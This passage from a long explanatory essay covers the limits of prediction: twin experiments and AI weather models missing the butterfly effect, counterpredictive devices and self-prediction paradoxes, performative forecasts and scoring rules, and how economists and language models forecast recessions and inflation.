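Later estimates mostly come from twin experiments. Researchers run a model twice from almost identical states, and treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. Both runs use the same model, so the forecast has no model error, and any loss of accuracy comes from the difference in starting states.

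In 2019 Fuqing Zhang of Penn State and his colleagues ran ensembles with ECMWF's model and twin experiments with an American model on a 3-km grid. They concluded that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would extend forecasts of midlatitude weather by up to five days, from about ten to about fifteen. Forecasts of thunderstorms would gain much less. Kerry Emanuel, a member of the team, said in Penn State's announcement that Lorenz had proved that "one cannot predict the weather beyond some time horizon, even in principle". That is too strong, because Lorenz proposed the limit but did not prove it, and twin experiments can only show how models behave. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned Zhang's methods. His team kept the five-day figure in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), as the most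 that a nearly perfect model could gain.

If forecasts gain a day of reach per decade, gaining five days would take about fifty years. Hakim (2025) quotes a similar estimate, that forecasting could reach its limit in 40 to 50 years if it kept improving at the recent rate.

Twin experiments can also show directly that reducing the starting uncertainty has diminishing returns. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) cut the starting uncertainty for 12 real cases in steps, from its current level to a thousandth of it. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) did the same for one case with ICON, a physics-based model that the German weather service uses. Down to about a tenth of current uncertainty, each reduction by the same factor extended the forecast range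 by the same amount of time. Below that, smaller starting errors grew faster, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

The estimate of 12 to 13 days would change with the amount of error a user tolerates, and Selz and Craig call their threshold arbitrary. They also lacked the resources to run their finest version of ICON, with a 2.5-km grid, for long enough to include it in the estimate. The estimate therefore comes from coarser grids, which only approximate the thunderclouds where the fastest error growth begins. Vonich and Hakim cite other twin experiments in which the limit was about 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

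### AI forecasts and the missing butterfly

Developers train most AI weather models on about forty years of reconstructed global weather, usually ECMWF's ERA5 dataset, instead of programming them with the equations of physics. Each model is a neural network that learns to predict the weather some hours ahead from the weather at one moment. To forecast further ahead, developers feed each prediction back in as the next input.

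ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Both run 15 days ahead. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), AI models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts at ranges of up to ten days and, once trained, run at least ten thousand times faster. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes them as excelling at up to 15 days. These improvements fall within the traditional limit, so they don't test whether it exists.

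In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether an AI model has such a limit. They ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model ICON from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the initial conditions. In ICON the differences grew very rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather the variance of the wind between runs only tripled over three days, and it ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Reducing the starting differences a thousandfold hardly changed their growth rate, so in Pangu-Weather better measurements would extend the forecast without limit.

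The 2026 study extended the test to six AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Chen and colleagues examined four models designed to produce ensembles, including ECMWF's, and found that these also reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors poorly. All three studies of AI models use forecasts that start from the same day, 26 June 2021. Other dates might give different results, although a global forecast covers many kinds of weather at once.

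An AI model can apparently forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Training data leave out the fastest and smallest motions, but a network can still learn their average effect on larger ones, and it avoids the errors that come from simulating them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues separately ran Pangu-Weather's four networks, each of which uses a different time step. With 24-hour steps, the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, much as in ICON, but the useful range fell to 2.0 days.

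The hourly network also feeds its output back 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in a much simpler model of the atmosphere, adding the small-scale variables to the training data also made forecasts of the large scales worse. These results are consistent with the theorem that more information cannot make the best possible forecast worse, because the networks do not make the best possible use of their information.

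### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere may be predictable for about twice as long as the traditional limit. They ran GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, on weather from 2020, which was not in its training data. They started the first forecast from the ERA5 estimate of the weather at a given moment and compared the result with what happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the total error. They adjusted all the starting values to reduce that error, reran the forecast, and repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then gradually more.

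For 732 starting times, adjustments of this kind over 14 days cut the average error at day ten by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the matching was extended to 32 days. The correlation between the resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns and the real weather stayed above the conventional threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33.

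A forecast 33 days ahead is less useful than it sounds. Suppose departures from normal are measured in units where their variance is 1, and the forecasts vary as much as the weather does. If the correlation between forecast and weather is r, the forecast's mean squared error is 2(1 − r), while always predicting normal weather gives an error of 1. The forecast therefore beats the long-run average only when r is above 0.5. The significance test required a correlation of only about 0.32, which gives an error of 1.36. Shrinking the predicted departures to 32% of their size lowers the error to 1 − r², or 0.90, so even a corrected forecast removes only a tenth of the error from predicting normal weather. At 27.5 days, the same kind of correction would remove 36%.

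The more serious difficulty is that the method requires knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They cannot yet find one in advance. When they added the average adjustment to every starting state, which requires no knowledge of the particular case, the error fell by just 1 to 2%. Voosen's (2025) news report in *Science*, *30-day forecast?*, raised the same reservation, noting that the tests used only past weather.

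Some of the adjustments also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. They point out that Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information. But if the adjustments had only brought the starting state closer to the truth, they should still have helped it more.

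Vonich and Hakim's best argument is that their forecasts follow the real atmosphere rather than another run of the same model. If errors from small eddies destroyed all predictability in two weeks, they reason, no starting state should give a good forecast beyond that. They could adjust the weather at only two times to match it at up to 128 later times, which leaves little room to encode the outcome in the starting state. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the weather, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

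This reasoning has a gap. Lorenz's argument implies that two atmospheres differing only in their smallest eddies can have entirely different weather a month later. GraphCast's grid cells, about 110 km wide, are too coarse to represent this initial difference. Once the later weather is known, the procedure might still find a slightly different large-scale starting state for each atmosphere that leads to the right weather, but a forecaster on the first day could not tell which to use. The adjustment would then be more like the pinball player's well-aimed push than a better measurement. Researchers could check this by applying the procedure to pairs of runs from a fine-grained physics model that start almost identically and then diverge.

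Precision is another obstacle. Beyond 14 days the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, and no observing system measures the atmosphere that precisely. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable than AI models for questions about the limit, and they cite Vonich and Hakim for the alternative view. Physics-based models can also be wrong about small-scale errors, so the real limit could lie beyond two weeks, but nobody has yet shown this with forecasts made in advance.

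### What outlasts daily weather

A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month may still be able to forecast the month's average rainfall, because daily errors partly cancel. Averaging the runs of an ensemble helps in a similar way. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which ensemble forecasts retained some skill for about 23 days.

Beyond that range, forecasts get most of their skill from parts of the world that change more slowly than the air. The top three metres or so of the ocean can hold as much heat as the whole atmosphere, so unusual sea temperatures persist for months and influence the weather during that time. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and shifts rainfall around the world. Forecasters can often predict it six months or more ahead, though predictions made in the northern spring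 are less reliable.

Knowing that El Niño is coming changes the odds for a season but doesn't make the outcome certain. Suppose it comes one year in three and gives a region a 50% chance of a wet winter, compared with 25% in other years. Wet winters then come one year in three overall, and a forecaster who always gives that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.222. One who always knows whether El Niño is coming scores 0.208, only about 6% better. A reservoir manager who faces the same decision every year could still benefit from the improvement, but most of the uncertainty about any single winter remains.

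Climate averages can be predicted even further ahead. Anyone can predict decades in advance, without knowing today's weather, that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Lorenz distinguished this kind of predictability, which depends on outside influences such as sunlight and greenhouse gases, from the kind that depends on the starting state. Errors in the starting state eventually stop mattering for a climate forecast because it covers averages rather than individual days.

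Climate forecasts have other uncertainties. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C in the long run. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming, which better observations and models could reduce. AI models trained on past weather may help less with this than with daily forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the small-scale physics missing from the training data could matter more over decades. They also note that simplified data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce the response to outside influences. A forecast for 2100 also requires an estimate of how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends partly on how they react to the forecasts.

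## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

People who learn what someone expects them to do may do something else, so a prediction of their behaviour can become one of its causes. This limits prediction even for someone with exact measurements in a world without quantum chance. Meteorologists don't face this problem, because a storm follows the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it.

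### The box that does the opposite

A box with a red light and a green light can be programmed to take a prediction of which light will flash next and then flash the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine a counterpredictive device. A beginner could program one, and it runs on ordinary deterministic rules, yet any prediction typed into it will be wrong, however much the predictor knows.

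*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to an equation. Let P be the predicted color and A the color the box flashes, with 0 for red and 1 for green. A correct prediction needs P = A, but the box flashes the color that wasn't predicted, so A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The laws of nature can still determine everything that happens. Suppose the predictor is a computer that prints 0 whenever it finds no solution, which makes the box flash green. Anyone who knows the set-up can work this out in advance. The computer can too, but it can't use the result, because printing 1 would make the box flash red. An observer who writes "green" on a slip of paper and hides it from the box will be right. The set-up therefore limits what a predictor can correctly announce to the box, but it doesn't settle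 what a hidden observer could know.

Takács goes much further and concludes that the paradox shows determinism to be self-contradictory. The equations don't support this. In a deterministic world, the starting state and the laws give one value for P and one for A, and here they differ. This is a contradiction only if P must equal A, which determinism doesn't require. People's worries about determinism also have little to do with predictors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* observes, the alarming thought is that the distant past fixes our actions, whether or not any demon can foresee them.

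Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that a person, like the box, can defy a prediction even if the predictor knows everything about her. He supports this with an experiment anyone can try. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one announcement that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

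The logician Kurt Gödel accepted that people could defy a prediction of their own behaviour but thought that the occasion would never arise. According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he believed that a complete theory of human behaviour was possible, and concluded that "no mischievous person will learn it". He compared this to time travellers never managing to kill their past selves. But no known law would stop a mischievous person from learning such a theory. The theory could predict her behaviour correctly without giving her a true statement of what she would do after reading it.

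### Keeping the prediction secret

Before Scriven, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a predicting machine could not fully predict itself. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he argued in two ways that a machine cannot contain a complete description of itself, including its own act of describing. A more powerful machine outside it might still have enough information. Another argument relies on Gödel's proof that some mathematical questions have no proof either way within a given system. Popper has the machine predict whether it will later answer such a question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could return an error message for mathematical questions and easily predict that it would do so.

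Scriven traced the difficulty to the wishes of the person being predicted rather than to the predictor's self-knowledge. His example is a person who above all wants to avoid doing what the predictor expects, as a general or a poker player might. He claimed that keeping the prediction secret would not always help, because she could have the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to repeat its calculation. She would then work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven inferred that the information could not imply any correct prediction of what she would do.

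Rummens and Cuypers object that he confuses what the information implies with what someone inside the situation can deduce. Deducing something is a physical event that the other party can react to, whereas an implication holds whether or not anyone draws it. In a deterministic world, a full description of both parties still implies what the person will do.

The most damaging reply to Scriven's paper came a year later, when Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that his argument requires both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations. To predict the avoider, the predictor has to follow her reasoning, which includes her attempt to follow the predictor's. Suppose, for illustration, that following a calculation always takes more steps than the calculation itself. The predictor and the avoider would each need more steps than the other, so they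 can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider has no prediction to defy, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

For any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape it, and for any given avoider, there could be a predictor powerful enough to catch her. But Scriven's argument needed a single avoider who could escape every possible predictor, and Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe in one.

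Their reply works for secret predictions but not for announced ones. Rummens and Cuypers stipulate that the prediction must reach the box at a fixed time before it acts. Extra speed makes no difference, since the box only has to read the prediction and do the opposite. A system far more capable than any person could therefore protect its predictions about people by keeping them secret, at least until a similarly capable system started advising those people.

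An avoider with no such adviser could still choose by tossing a coin. Scriven points out that if someone uses a good randomiser to choose among n options, the predictor has only a 1 in n chance of being right. If the randomiser uses quantum events, then as far as anyone knows, even the best hidden predictor can give only the probabilities.

### Why determinism does not supply a predictor

Laplace's demon knows the state of the whole universe. Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could know this, even if the laws are deterministic.

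Suppose a forecaster wants to be certain today about what will happen in her laboratory at this time tomorrow. Because nothing travels faster than light, only events within one light-day of the laboratory can affect it by then. That is about 26 billion kilometres, nearly six times the distance to Neptune. Light from the edge of this region takes a day to reach her, so she cannot know what is happening there now. A burst of radiation leaving the edge now would arrive tomorrow without warning. She is no better off in Newton's physics, which has no speed limit. However many past events she knows about, something else could change the result, so she would also have to know that her list was complete.

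For most purposes this uncertainty is tiny. It is the difference between certainty and a probability extremely close to 1, and someone planning tomorrow's experiment can ignore radiation from beyond Neptune. Ismael goes further and holds that the distant events are not yet settled from the forecaster's point of view. Whether this is true depends on how one interprets time in relativity, but the forecaster lacks the information either way. Five years later, in the talk *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), Ismael extended the claim to every physical theory, arguing that no such demon could exist in the world.

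A hidden observer also has to gather information without disturbing what she observes. Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can neglect the gravitational pull of their own calculations on Jupiter. A brain may be harder to observe without disturbing it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks how well any observer allowed by physics could predict a particular brain without destroying it. Quantum theory forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, but how much this matters depends on how sensitive the brain's behaviour is to such fine detail. Aaronson regards the question as open. If the behaviour is sensitive enough, a hidden observer might be unable to give even reliable probabilities.

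### Limits from logic and computation

Alan Turing used a similar reversal in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D must be wrong, so H cannot exist.

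The proof applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of internal states, so if it receives no new input it must eventually stop or repeat a state. In principle, running it for long enough would show which. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, some processes have no general shortcut, and a predictor may have to work through them step by step. It is much easier to predict whether a program will stop within the next hour, because a computer twice as fast can find out in half an hour.

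The physicist Seth Lloyd has applied the halting problem to human choice, arguing that people cannot in general know what they will decide without going through the decision. Ismael replies that even if a person had a perfect shortcut for predicting her decision, the result would become one more thing to consider, and she could decide against it, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

Wolpert proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that no physical computer can correctly predict every aspect of every other system in advance. This limit doesn't require infinite memory or chaos. Some questions cannot be asked of a given computer, and errors are unavoidable even among the questions it can be asked.

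In a simplified case, two machines must each answer a question by noon. The first has to say whether the second will answer yes, and the second has to say whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong. Making the machines infinitely fast would not help, and Wolpert shows that even including the correct answer in a computer's input doesn't make it infallible. At most one infallible computer could therefore exist in a universe, and only if its existence ruled out another equally powerful one.

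The theorem gives no estimate of how often a computer must be wrong. Two machines that answer questions about comets could both be right every time, and could also predict most of each other's behaviour. The result probably matters in practice mainly when powerful systems have to predict each other.

Shane Legg applied the reversal to sequences of 0s and 1s in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any program that predicts the next digit from the digits so far, he constructed a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program gets every digit wrong.

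These sequences can be simple. A program that first guesses 0 and then repeats the last digit it saw gets every digit wrong on the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but another predictor can succeed on that sequence. Legg also showed that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be roughly that complex. No short program can therefore predict everything that longer programs can generate.

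There is no obvious reason to expect a natural process to produce the one sequence that defeats a particular forecaster, but an opponent with a copy of her program has a reason to produce it. Legg's construction therefore matters most in contests, where it gives a forecaster a practical reason to keep her methods secret. Far more often, forecasting is difficult because people react to the forecast once it is announced, which can happen without an opponent.

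### Forecasts that change the odds

A self-affecting prediction is one whose announcement changes the chance that it comes true. Economists often call them reflexive, and computer scientists call them performative. Predictions about physical objects can also be self-affecting. Scriven notes that even Halley's forecast of a comet's return could have failed if announcing it had led someone to intercept and destroy the comet.

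Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and let f(p) be its probability after people react to the announcement. The forecast is self-consistent, meaning still correct after the reaction, if f(p) = p. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people respond to it. Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

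To prove that a self-consistent forecast exists for a single probability, suppose that f is continuous, meaning that the chance does not jump as the announced probability p changes gradually. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no chance is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no chance is above 1. Since the difference also changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a self-consistent forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

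Suppose that a town may run short of water this summer, and that people use less water when they expect a shortage. Let the response be

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the forecaster announces no risk of a water shortage, people water their lawns and the chance of a shortage is 90%. If she announces 90%, they save so much water that the chance falls to 36%. If she announces a probability p, the chance becomes 0.9 − 0.6p. This equals p when p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, so a forecast of 56.25% is still correct after people react to it.

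To calculate this number, she needs to know the response. If she thinks the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.6, she will announce 60%, and the true chance will be 54%. Trial and error can also work if she makes similar forecasts every year. If she starts by announcing 90%, she sees a chance of 36% and announces that next. Her following announcements are 68%, 49% and 61%, each closer to 56.25%, because each error is 0.6 times the size of the last. If the response were steeper than 1, her announcements would overshoot by more each time, even though a self-consistent forecast would still exist.

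*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this to models whose use changes the data they later face. For example, a lender's model may lead to higher interest rates for risky borrowers, which make them more likely to default. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining the model on the new data leads to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved enough. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, "weakly enough" means that the slope of the response is less than 1, as in the town.

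A bank run is different because a warning makes it more likely. Suppose that depositors stay calm if the announced chance of a run is below 30%, which leaves a real chance of 5%. If the announced chance is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. Both 5% and 99% are self-consistent. (If the response rose steeply but smoothly, there would also be a self-consistent forecast near 30%, but any small error would push depositors towards calm or panic.)

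The forecaster cannot use her knowledge of the bank to decide which number to announce, because either would prove correct. In effect, she chooses whether a run will happen. Ismael describes a purer case, in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer will be true, so the machine's designers have to choose one on some other basis, however good its predictions are.

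If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once it is announced. Suppose drivers use a mountain road unless the announced chance of a traffic jam is above 50%. If they use it, the chance of a jam is 80%, and if most of them avoid it, the chance is 20%. Any announcement up to 50% is therefore too low, and any announcement above 50% is too high. Scriven raised this difficulty against Simon, since the predicted winner of an election changes when the forecast crosses 50%, which might change some voters' minds at once.

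Forecasting the red and green box fails for the same reason if the box accepts probabilities and flashes whichever colour the forecaster considers less likely. But if the forecaster gives green a probability of p and the box flashes green with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. Scriven overlooked this when he claimed that a contrary person could falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. In his example, a person who hears that she will choose a certain way r% of the time does so (100 − r)% of the time. If r is 50, the prediction comes true. To falsify every such prediction, she would need a rule that makes her frequency of choosing that way jump at some value of r, as the first box switches colours at p = 0.5.

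Large groups are often easier to forecast than a single contrary person because their members respond to a forecast at different thresholds. If some drivers turn back when the announced chance of congestion reaches 30%, others at 40% and others at 70%, total traffic changes gradually as the announced chance rises. Abrupt changes become more likely when many people respond at the same threshold, or when one person's decision settles the outcome.

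### When accuracy rewards the wrong forecast

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, a forecaster may get a better score by announcing something else. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because an honest forecaster cannot change the chance of the event. If the chance depends on her announcement, her expected score is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)²

The squared gap is still zero for a self-consistent forecast. But the other part, which she couldn't control before, now depends on p, and she can reduce it by pushing the chance towards 0 or 1. Near a self-consistent forecast, a small change in p adds almost nothing to the squared gap but usually changes the other part noticeably, so she can gain by moving slightly away from the correct number.

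| Case | Self-consistent forecast and its expected score | Best-scoring forecast and its expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Water shortage | 0.5625 (0.2461) | 0.545 (0.2455) |
| Bank run | 0.05 (0.0475) or 0.99 (0.0099) | 0.99 (0.0099) |
| Traffic jam | none | 0.5 (0.25) |

For the water shortage, the best-scoring announcement is about 54.5%, which makes the true chance about 57.3%, a small distortion. In the bank example, the distortion is disastrous, because a forecaster who cares only about her score would announce 99% and cause the run. Her forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and no one could tell from her record that a calm announcement would have saved the bank. For the traffic jam, no announcement scores better than saying 50% about everything. A hidden observer who has heard the announcement knows that the true chance is 80% or 20%, and scores 0.16.

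Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that scoring rules that reward honesty under ordinary conditions usually fail to reward self-consistent forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome. For events with two possible outcomes, they show how to design a rule whose best-scoring forecasts are arbitrarily close to self-consistent, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the probability. They also prove that no rule can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes.

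A forecaster can avoid the distortion by treating the chance as fixed each time she revises her number, as in the yearly water forecasts, instead of asking how her announcement might improve her score. This leads her to 56.25% rather than 54.5%. At the bank, it would lead her to either 5% or 99%, depending on where she started. Sealing the forecast until after the event also restores the usual incentive to be honest, but then the town gets no warning and has no reason to save water.

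## Economies and markets

People can read forecasts about their economy and react to them. Economists have published such forecasts for decades, but the forecasts have been least reliable when people most wanted a warning.

### Recessions that forecasters missed

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them, about 12% of the cases studied. In April of the year before the recession, the average private forecast showed falling output for only 5 of the 153. That number rose to 14 by October, 84 by the following April, and 118 by October of the recession year. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

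These counts may make the forecasters look worse than they were. A growth forecast is a single number near the middle of what a forecaster thinks possible, so it usually falls below zero only when she considers a recession more likely than not. If she correctly puts the risk at 30% in dangerous years and 8% in the rest, her growth forecasts could miss every recession even though her probabilities would be informative.

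The slowness of the revisions is harder to excuse. The average forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3% in January 2008 and fell gradually over two years to about −3%. A forecaster who can foresee lowering her forecast again next month should lower it now, so steady revisions in one direction mean that she is not using all her information. The average can also drift if forecasters learn the news at different times, but then someone already had the information. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lose more reputation by being wrong than they gain by being right. They also found that forecasters missed strong booms, which fits a general reluctance to predict anything unusual.

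Forecasters also predict recessions that do not happen. In October 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, a Bloomberg Economics model put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100%. Economists in a Wall Street Journal survey that month put it at 63% on average. The economy instead grew by 2.5% to 3% in 2023. This outcome disproved the 100% forecast but not the 63% forecast, which allowed a 37% chance of no recession. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 1 and the second gets 0.40.

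### AI forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates

Language models are hard to test on past economic data because they may have seen the answers in training. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, asked Google's PaLM to forecast inflation for 2019 to 2023 and found that its errors were smaller than those of a leading survey of professional forecasters. They describe these forecasts as "in-sample", so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict an unknown future. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, make the same objection to testing language models on past data in general.

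*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's inflation forecasts made as if from an earlier date with those collected in real time. The backdated forecasts were about as good as those from standard methods, but the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. According to the investment newsletter *AI can't even forecast inflation*, the errors from May 2024 onwards were more than seven times those of a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. However, the training data for these versions of ChatGPT ended in April 2023 or April 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems that can search the web.

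*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI systems with the economists Bloomberg surveys. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the systems estimated 16 American economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out. The score weights each indicator by how strongly share prices have reacted to it in the past, and is set so that 0 matches the economists' median estimate and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest of the four, at 0.004, which is a tie with the economists. The AI systems tended to do better than the economists on production and housing, and worse on consumer prices.

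This was a test of estimating the present more than predicting the future. The estimates, called nowcasts, begin when the month in question is over or almost over and only the official count is missing. A tie on nowcasts is therefore little evidence about who would predict next year's recession.

In July and August 2026 Zhao and colleagues tried a team of AI agents in which one researched and another checked. It scored 0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080. The team departed less from the economists' forecast, and in the right direction more often, 54% of the time instead of 38%. The improvement may not last. Suppose that the economists are always wrong by an amount s, and that an agent departs from their forecast by m, in the right direction with probability h. Its expected squared error is

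h(s − m)² + (1 − h)(s + m)² = s² + m² − 2sm(2h − 1)

This is lower than the economists' error, s², only if m is less than 2s(2h − 1). The actual surprises averaged 0.62 on the study's scale, so being right 54% of the time would justify departures from the economists' forecasts of up to about 0.10. The team's departures averaged 0.26. Unless the team was lucky, it must have done better on the surprises that affected the error most.

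On interest rates, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that AI systems do not beat the market but are no worse. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test of decisions by the Federal Reserve from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system drew level with the market. The system's explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A forecaster who copies the market will tie with it. (Zhao and colleagues checked whether their systems had copied the economists and found no evidence of it.)

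Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times finding that superforecasters, people with a measured record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, were 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and the differences at each can be tiny. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters gave it a probability of 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. Going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.1536 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only for someone who is right more than 96% of the time, and sixteen meetings are too few to show that.

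### Why more knowledge may not be enough

Some recessions begin with events outside the economy, such as a war or a pandemic. A forecaster in early 2019 would have needed to predict a new virus to predict the 2020 recession. An and colleagues tested whether currency and debt crises explain the poor forecasts by leaving out the recessions that followed them. Forecasts of the remaining recessions were about as poor, so those crises don't account for the failures, but other shocks still could.

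Past cases are also scarce. The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020. Suppose a system searches 100,000 data series that have nothing to do with recessions, each as likely to rise as to fall in any year. The chance that a given series rose before all twelve recessions is 1 in 4,096, so about 24 series would do so by chance. Many of these could be ruled out because they also rose when no recession followed, but a system that can combine series has far more patterns to choose from. Data from other countries help less than the number of countries suggests, because one shock can push dozens of them into recession together.

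Forecasters also start from figures that later change. The American government first estimated that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised the fall to more than 8%. Even someone with a perfect model of the economy would still have started from the wrong figure. This uncertainty is largely reducible, unlike uncertainty about distant shocks. A system that tracked payments and deliveries as they happened might remove much of it.

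The economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper difficulty in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique: relationships in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Suppose that unemployment u depends on inflation π and on the inflation people expect, e, all in percent:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − e)

If people have long expected 2% inflation, the data on unemployment (u) and inflation (π), both in percent, will fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π perfectly. A government that trusts this line may raise inflation to 6% to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%.

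With more data from the years of low inflation, economists would only have measured the misleading line more precisely, just as Young's million observations from the wrong place gave no information about the hidden coin toss. Keeping the forecast secret wouldn't help either, because people react to the policy itself. Lucas still allowed that forecasting under a new policy was possible. He wanted economists to model people's aims and how they form expectations, and someone who knew the full equation could have predicted the return to 5%. A system that understood people well would therefore be less exposed to his critique than one that only found patterns in the data.

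Human forecasters seem to have had an advantage over statistical methods in periods of policy change. *LGB+* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods on American data, attributes this advantage to their judgment and up-to-date information. Language models can also use current news. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation rose from about 2.7% to about 3%, close to the figure later published. That day, an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation.

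Wide reading doesn't guarantee good forecasts. According to *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, the investment firm BlackRock experimented with language models and then focused more on models that update continuously. The firm also compares 300 market variables with their past values to find periods that resemble the present.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

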